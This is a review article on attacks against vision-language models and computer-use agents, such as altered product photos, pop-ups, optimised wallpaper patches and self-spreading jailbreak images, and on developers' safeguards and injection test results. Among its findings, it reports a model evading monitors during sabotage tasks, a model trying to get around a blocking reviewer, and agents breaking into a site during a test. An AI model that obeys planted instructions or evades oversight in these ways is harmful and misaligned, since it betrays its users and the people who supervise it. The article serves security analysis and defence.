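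The software that turns the VLM's text into mouse and keyboard actions checks only the format of a command, not whether it serves the user. An attacker who controls that text therefore controls the mouse and keyboard, unless the developer has added another check. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues had already used an altered image to make a model with access to tools issue a malicious command. Agents are harder to attack in one respect, because the attacker usually controls only a small part of the screen and can't choose when the agent will see it.

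### A seller's product photo

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (June 2024), Wu, Shah and colleagues tested this kind of limited attacker in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change only their own content. For example, the user might want the agent to compare several products, while the seller wants it to put a particular one in the cart.

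The seller could change each colour value in one product photo by up to 16 out of 256. The photo took up less than 5% of the page. The attack's success depended mostly on whether the seller had the weights of any part of the agent.

Some agents use a small open model to caption the pictures on a page, then pass the captions to a commercial model. The seller can download the captioning model and optimise the photo until its caption contains the planted instruction. This succeeded for 92% of captions. An agent based on GPT-4o then carried out the seller's goal in 31% of tasks, and one based on GPT-4V did so in 67%, the paper's headline figure.

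Without an open captioning model, the seller had to optimise the photo on public CLIP encoders and hope that the attack transferred. It succeeded 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% of the time when GPT-4o worked from the screenshot alone. Typed text in the product description succeeded 40% of the time, more often than any of the image attacks on GPT-4o.

The abstract accurately describes these as successful attacks on agents that use "black-box frontier LMs", but the highest success rates came from a white-box attack on the open component next to the commercial model. The 10% rate for a fully closed agent is consistent with earlier findings that jailbreak images transfer poorly, although one hijacked purchase in ten would still be a serious problem for a shop's customers.

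All these rates also apply only to agents that have reached the altered photo, because each test started on the page where it appeared. Wu and colleagues chose this starting point to measure what happens after exposure. In ordinary use, many agents would never open that page.

They also tested agents with an evaluator, a model that reviews a completed attempt and can have the agent try again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an unaltered caption. It rose to 36% when the evaluator, too, received the altered caption, because the evaluator then approved more of the hijacked attempts and rejected some correct ones.

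### Pop-ups that a person would ignore

The seller's photo had to look normal to human shoppers. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) argue in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that a normal appearance matters less when nobody is watching the screen. They showed agents crude pop-ups with a short phrase to attract attention, an instruction to click and a label such as "OK". They used no gradients or model weights.

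They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on easy tasks, 50 in OSWorld, a simulated desktop environment, and 72 in VisualWebArena. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The share of tasks they completed fell by 47% in relative terms, from an average of about 35% to 18%. Many agents struggled even without pop-ups.

In the default setting, the attacker knows the user's request, and the pop-up summarizes it in a few words. A real advertiser would rarely know the request, so the researchers also tried a fake virus warning and a guess at the request based on what was on the screen. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web. Some agents received a plain screenshot, and others received a screenshot with numbered elements and a text description.

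| Text on the pop-up | Desktop, plain screenshot | Desktop, numbered elements | Web, numbered elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual request | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| A fake virus warning | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| A guess at the request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |

On the web, the attacks were much less effective when the attacker had to guess the user's request. On the desktop, the fake virus warning worked almost as well as a pop-up written with knowledge of the request, at least against agents that saw only the screenshot. These agents tended to click the warning to deal with the supposed virus before continuing with the user's task. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement reduced the clicks but was far from eliminating them.

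The test software ignored clicks on the pop-ups, so the study measures how easily an agent is distracted. Any malware or fraudulent website that a click might lead to is hypothetical. The pop-ups also appeared at every step where there was room for them, and few real websites would show them that often.

### Patches in wallpapers and social media posts

Aichberger and colleagues returned to gradient-based attacks in March 2025. They optimised a patch of the screen, such as a piece of desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, to make the VLM write a complete series of commands rather than produce a single click. In their illustration, the commands send the user's private data to the attacker.

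In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

minimise L(f(p, q(s + δ)), y), with |δ| ≤ ε inside the patch and δ = 0 outside it

- s is the screenshot with the parser's numbered boxes on it.
- q shrinks or enlarges the screenshot to the size that the VLM accepts.
- p is all the text that the VLM receives, including the user's request.
- f is the VLM, and y is the series of commands that the attacker wants.
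- L is a penalty that falls as y becomes more likely.

Screenshots store pixel values as whole numbers, so the optimised patch must still work after rounding. The patch must not overlap the parser's boxes or change where the parser draws them. The commands in y also have to be in the exact format the agent's software requires, or they won't run.

Aichberger and colleagues report that their patches also worked with requests and screen layouts they hadn't used in the optimisation, and when an agent came across a patch partway through a harmless task. Wallpaper is therefore a practical hiding place, since the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask or when.

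The attacker needs the weights of the VLM, so people who run an open model as their agent are the most exposed. The patch would have to transfer to work against agents built on closed models, and the evidence suggests that this is unlikely.

### A simulated epidemic

Aichberger and colleagues mention that a patch could also make the agent like or share the post containing it, so that more agents would see it. Earlier, in February 2024, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of spread in *Agent Smith*, with up to one million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, chatting in pairs.

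In each round, the software randomly assigned half of the agents to ask questions and half to answer. Each questioner chose a picture from its album of recent images and sent it with a question, and the answerer saved the picture in its own album. Gu and colleagues optimised one image so that questioners would choose it whatever they planned to discuss, and so that both the questioner and the answerer would then write a particular harmful text.

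If c is the share of agents carrying the image in round t, then on average the share in the next round is:

c(t+1) = (1 − γ) · c(t) + β · c(t) · (1 − c(t)) / 2

β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to a partner who doesn't have it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image as newer pictures push it out of the album. The division by two is there because only questioners pass pictures on. While carriers are rare, their number grows by a factor of about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. The image therefore spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. A defence that pushes β below that threshold would work in theory, but the researchers leave open how to build one.

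In a simulation with 256 agents and fairly varied conversations, an image altered only in a thin border had affected 89% of the agents by round 16 and 99.5% by round 24. With a million agents, almost all were affected within 27 to 31 rounds.

The paper's subtitle is accurate that "a single image" can jailbreak a million agents, but the paper is inconsistent about how many agents had the image at the start. According to a caption, the researchers gave it to one agent, but according to the description of the experiment, they put it in the albums of 1,024 agents to save computation. The arithmetic supports the description. Even with β = 1 and γ = 0, carriers multiply by at most 1.5 per round on average, so going from one to a million would take about 34 rounds. Starting with one agent would only have delayed the epidemic.

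A more important limitation is that the simulation was close to ideal for the attacker. Gu and colleagues had the weights of the model that every agent used. When half the agents ran InstructBLIP instead, the researchers built the image using both models. The agents also exchanged pictures with random strangers every round and had no other tasks. The study is good evidence that an image can spread through copies of a known model that share pictures automatically, but it doesn't show that such a population exists outside the simulation.

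### Claims about commercial products

By 2025 companies were selling agents that browse the web for their users. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser that year, Willison's biggest complaint in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* was that the company had given few details about how it was dealing with prompt injection. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, then discussed the risk publicly.

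In July 2026 DeepKeep, which sells security for AI systems, announced what it called a new class of vulnerability, "InkJect". According to IT-Online, DeepKeep planted instructions in an image in a public code repository. A developer then asked a model to use the repository to add a simple information page to a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use, without mentioning it.

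DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible, and that faint or distorted text got past software that scans images for words. It reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. The published account includes no success rates and no response from either company, so for now these are the claims of a vendor whose products are meant to address the danger.

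The claims are plausible, since the models in the medical studies also followed text in images. But Goodside had demonstrated an attack using hidden text in a picture on GPT-4V almost three years earlier, so this is hardly a new class of attack. Evidence that it reliably produces backdoors in code from recent models would be new, but to provide that, DeepKeep would have to publish how many attempts it made and how many succeeded.

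### Are these attacks jailbreaks?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, like Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, separate their work from jailbreaking on the ground that the user is the victim. But a jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal, whoever the victim is. Most of these attacks don't, since a model has no particular reason to refuse to mention a sale or click a button. Clusmann and colleagues write that hidden instructions can "bypass guardrails", but making a model describe a scan falsely may not require bypassing any.

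*Agent Smith* is an exception. It uses target texts that LLaVA-1.5 normally declined to go along with, so the word "jailbreak" is reasonable even though a third party plants the image. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which the user is the attacker but wants to steal data rather than get a forbidden answer. The attack targets a system that searches a private picture collection. Uploading images that contained instructions recovered up to 611 different radiology images in 2,500 queries.

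The term "jailbreak" could reasonably be used more broadly. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resisted their attacks better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give untrusted text less authority than the user's instructions. If a developer trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text and the model follows them anyway, it has failed at something it was trained to do, much as a jailbroken model has.

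The narrower meaning of "jailbreak" still seems better, because the two failures need different remedies. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still click on every pop-up. Using one word for both also encourages people to compare success rates that have little in common, such as the share of forbidden questions answered and the share of pop-ups clicked.

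## How developers' stated safeguards changed

The focus of developers' documents shifted along with the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4V card of September 2023 mainly reported how often the model refused forbidden requests in pictures, and its GPT-4o card of August 2024 compared refusals of typed and spoken requests. By 2026, many of the attack rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published concerned agents and planted instructions. Harmful requests in pictures got much less space, and the results are hard to interpret.

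### Pictures in the recent cards

A short section on vision in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports how often the model replied safely to forbidden requests that combined text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI first used these image tests for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. It had meanwhile added harder tests for typed requests, built from real conversations, because recent models scored so well on the old ones that the results no longer showed much progress. It mentions no harder image tests, so a good score on the existing ones could partly reflect their age.

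The Astra card has a separate section on jailbreaks. OpenAI used automated attackers to write adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, then counted how often the model refused. It doesn't report these results separately by type of input. The card therefore shows how Astra handles forbidden requests that include a picture, and how it handles jailbreaks in general, but not how it handles jailbreaks that use a picture. The GPT-4V card did describe a test of this.

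The newer card does improve on the older one in another way, because OpenAI ran both sets of tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product. The perfect score on screenshots in 2023 was for the model and its filters combined. But the new figures don't show what an attacker would face in ChatGPT.

Google's approach is harder to use because it reports image safety only as a change from the previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists image safety separately, with a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The equivalent figures for text and for multiple languages are +0.10% and +0.11%, both marked "non-egregious". That note suggests that a plus sign means more violations, in which case the model became very slightly safer with images.

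The change means little without a starting level, though. A company deciding whether to use a model would want to know whether its rate of unsafe replies fell from 1.33% to 1% or from 30.33% to 30%, and both drops would give the same figure.

The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) divides the results on harmful requests by topic and conversation length, rather than by type of input. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single requests than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's main explanation of its jailbreak precautions concerns cybersecurity classifiers. It chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce their false alarms.

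Developers also don't always publish safety documents when they release a model. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. Google may well have done the testing, but nobody outside the company could check the results in the meantime.

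Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the company's published cards back to Gemini 1.0. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card was last updated on 27 June 2025 and the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026, so the first versions may be older. Google also lists separate cards for several generations of audio models, up to Gemini 3.8 Audio in September 2026. Readers may therefore have to look outside the main model's card to find out how safe Gemini is with speech.

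### Where the classifiers sit and what they miss

OpenAI's early moderation filters checked only words, whether transcribed from speech or read from a picture. In September 2024, OpenAI released omni-moderation and Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision, classifiers that both examine the image itself. Google followed with ShieldGemma 2, which checks images against policies on sexual content, dangerous content and violence, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*. Google recommends using it to filter images before they reach a vision-language model.

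ShieldGemma 2 checks the picture but not the user's question about it. That can stop a gory photograph but is not enough to stop the compositional attacks of 2023, in which the picture and the text each look harmless. For example, a photograph of cleaning products could accompany a question about removing stains or about poisoning someone, and a filter that receives only the photograph would classify it the same way in both cases.

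Google's internal test used around 500 images per policy, all from its own generation pipeline, so the results may not apply to screenshots or photographs of printed text. Harmful images made up 39% of the examples for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence, far higher shares than a real service would receive.

This matters a great deal for false alarms. Take an invented classifier that catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The share of flagged images that are really harmful is:

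precision = 0.9 · h / (0.9 · h + 0.05 · (1 − h))

Here h is the share of harmful images among the images the classifier receives. When h is 32%, as in the violence test, precision is 89%. If only one image in a thousand is harmful, precision drops to about 2%, meaning that about 98 of every 100 blocked images are harmless, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. A developer who finds so many false blocks unacceptable will probably raise the threshold for blocking, and the filter will then miss more attacks.

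NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Content Safety classifier examines the typed prompt, the model's response and, optionally, one image together. In principle, it can recognise a harmful combination of text and image, and if it misses a harmful request in the input, the response may still reveal it. But it accepts only one image, so it can't compare the frames of a video, and it doesn't process sound.

In its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a more elaborate check for image generation. A multimodal model, trained to reason about content policies, examines all the text and images that go into the generator, then the finished picture before the user receives it. In the later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI adds that it also trained this monitor to reason about the intent of a prompt. Checking the output is sensible because disguising a request doesn't make the resulting picture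 any less forbidden. Both cards concern pictures that the system makes, not its written answers about pictures that users upload.

Some of the newest filters examine the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a request, rather than the request itself. In a post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI says that it added such filters, called activation classifiers, to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Typed and drawn requests both end up as numbers inside the same model, so this approach might seem to solve the problem they pose.

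In the *MMAligner* experiments, harmful requests with pictures often failed to trigger the refusal mechanism inside open models. An activation classifier trained only on text might miss these requests for the same reason. Training it on pictures too could help, but OpenAI's post doesn't cover this.

Who operates the filter also varies. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for companies that build on Gemini, describes content filters with adjustable thresholds, a second Gemini model to screen content, and Model Armor, which protects against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Two chatbots built on the same Gemini model could therefore have very different protection, depending on which of these their builders turn on.

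Anthropic has gone further in separating the model from its filters. In November 2026 it released one model under two names, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for the general public and has strong classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older Claude model answers instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks less.

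### Safeguards for models that act

Refusals and content filters do little against planted instructions, so developers of agents needed other safeguards. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it warned developers that instructions on web pages or in images could override the user's.

OpenAI's safeguards for Operator, released in January 2025, relied largely on keeping the user involved. Operator asked for approval before important steps such as placing an order, and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI also trained it to decline some tasks, including bank transactions. These measures limit what a successful attack can do, even if the attacker has already deceived the model.

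The Astra card contains unusually direct evidence on whether having an agent ask the user before acting prevents bad outcomes. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software such as email, messaging and project management. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but always had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes.

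| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaked data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but its data leaks by less than two fifths, and it made no real difference to Astra's leaks. A purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask, but a leak can happen in a step that looks routine. For example, Rehberger's attack on GPT-4V leaked a conversation when ChatGPT loaded an image.

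Most of the improvement between the two models came from training rather than the policy. Astra without the policy had a lower overall rate than Sol with it. This is encouraging if the training also works against real attackers, but OpenAI describes the tests as involving confusing tasks, not hidden commands, so they mainly measure carelessness. The policy is also text that the agent has to obey, so an attacker who can get an agent to ignore its user might get it to ignore the policy too.

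A check by a second model doesn't depend on the agent's obedience in the same way. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a feature, Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain risky commands and can block them. The agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked had no such check. In a test that began just after Auto-review had blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never tried to.

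OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. It admits that this monitoring has limits. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI told it to do so during certain sabotage tasks. An attack that works on the agent can also work on the monitor, as Wu and colleagues found with their evaluator.

Google focused on prompt injection at about the time its agents gained access to people's email. In *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind's security team presented a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5 and called it Google's most secure model family to date. The opening example is an assistant that summarises a user's latest emails, very close to the scenario Carlini and colleagues had described two years earlier.

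### What the injection tests measured

Anthropic has published some of the clearest comparisons of the same agent with and without safeguards. In a post on prompt injection, it reports tests of browser agents against an attacker that could change its approach after a failure and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No added safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
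|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones cut the rate by at least 80% on every model. The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model, since Sonnet 4 with them did much better than Opus 4.5 without them.

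The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where one did. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, it succeeded an average of 1.4 times per environment. That average could come from about one success in nearly every environment, or from many successes in one or two and none elsewhere. The first would be much worse for users, because an attacker usually needs to succeed only once.

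The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another test of Opus 4.5, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. As with repeated spoken requests, attacks succeeded quickly against some targets and hardly ever against others.

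The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and use of safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

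The graphical test is the closest of these to the multimodal attacks on agents, but it doesn't show that pictures caused the difference. The agent could also take other actions and was exposed to other material, and the figures don't separate planted text from optimised pixels. To measure the effect of the picture, Anthropic would have to give the agent the same instruction once as page text and once as an image, much as Gong and colleagues did with FigStep.

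Reported attack success rates then fell. Anthropic says in the summary of its Claude Opus 5 card, dated 24 July 2026, that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

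The claim "may have solved" is too strong for a test of 129 scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because a real attacker can look for a scenario that Anthropic didn't think of. According to the same article, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

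Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, had results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the system card. But it also refused malicious user requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent can evidently get better at resisting injected instructions while getting worse at refusing malicious requests from its own user, which is another reason to treat jailbreaks and prompt injection separately.

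OpenAI reports a similar improvement with Astra. It trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. The share of queries on which the model resisted an indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also tested whether users could override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because they had become too easy for recent models.

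OpenAI also had Gray Swan run an external test of 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If the attacks were equally hard and the attempts independent, those rates would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, only a 3.5-fold improvement.

The outside test is probably the better guide. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of attackers it used in the internal test, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. A 3.5-fold improvement is still substantial, but an attacker who makes 15 attempts has roughly a one in twelve chance of success.

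### Documented links to outside research

Developers rarely say that these changes were responses to the published attacks. The GPT-4V card is an exception because it cited Qi and colleagues, though for a point that their images didn't really support. OpenAI's December 2023 mitigation of the image leak was probably also a response to outsiders, Rehberger and Samoilenko.

In the Astra card, OpenAI explicitly links some changes to an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then tightened its internal controls and built a new test with tempting but forbidden targets. The Gray Swan tests are a clear case of outside researchers contributing directly, but those tests concern planted instructions.

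The links between research and safeguards are much weaker for harmful requests in pictures. OpenAI's section on vision mentions its own image tests but no public ones, such as FigStep or MM-SafetyBench. Developers may use those sets privately, and OpenAI's regression tests include jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But the published account shows only that results with pictures improved after the research. The link is also weak for confirmation before purchases, an obvious precaution for an agent that spends money, which OpenAI could have adopted without reading an academic paper.

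### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table lists the main documents by date. There is some continuity within each company, but the tests changed along with the models.

| Date | Document | Relevant results or contents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4V | Refusals of requests in pictures, including screenshots |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Refusals of the same requests typed and spoken |
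| May 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 security | Defences against indirect prompt injection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection by setting, number of attempts and safeguards |
| February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in image safety since the previous model |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Injection in coding, computer use and browsers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Image refusals, jailbreaks, injection and confirmation |
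| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmful requests and injection, compared with Opus 5 |

A newer card, for Fable and Mythos 5.2, again has a section on prompt injection in agents, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The published attack success rates from Gray Swan for 15 attempts are 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. Opus 5 may be more resistant, but this roughly fourfold difference is a fair comparison only if Anthropic and OpenAI used the same attacks, the same scoring and comparable safeguards. The attacks may differ because Gray Swan collects new ones over time, and OpenAI specifies that its set came from the first two quarters of 2026.

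Published success rates for attacks on Opus 4.5 range from 1.4% to 63%, depending on the test. Someone who compared one company's result on the test with the lowest rate to another company's result on the test with the highest could find a 45-fold difference between two identical models.

How a developer collects attacks can also distort comparisons between its own models. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts from attackers who had been asked to defeat past GPT models. It explains that this was bound to lower the scores of GPT-5.5 and Sol. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on its own random tenth of attacks. If the developer keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model scores 0% on the test and the newer one scores about 90%.

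OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. This tests whether Astra had only learned to resist one attacker, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. The same caution may apply to the refusal rates OpenAI reports for cyber jailbreaks, which are 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. Astra also improved on OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, which is more convincing because those attackers can respond to whichever model they face.

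OpenAI warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier system cards, since its policies, graders and test sets change. The model version can also differ, because OpenAI sometimes reruns a test on a later version of an older model. The safest comparison is therefore between columns of the same table.

A newer difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Companies' scores could also differ simply because some tests look more artificial than others.

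Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing all companies' models in the same way. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models from several companies in January. It used one protocol for language, pictures with text, and image generation, with established jailbreaks and 18 languages. This is a much better basis for ranking models than a collection of system cards. However, the report went out of date quickly because OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and it had no category for speech or agents.
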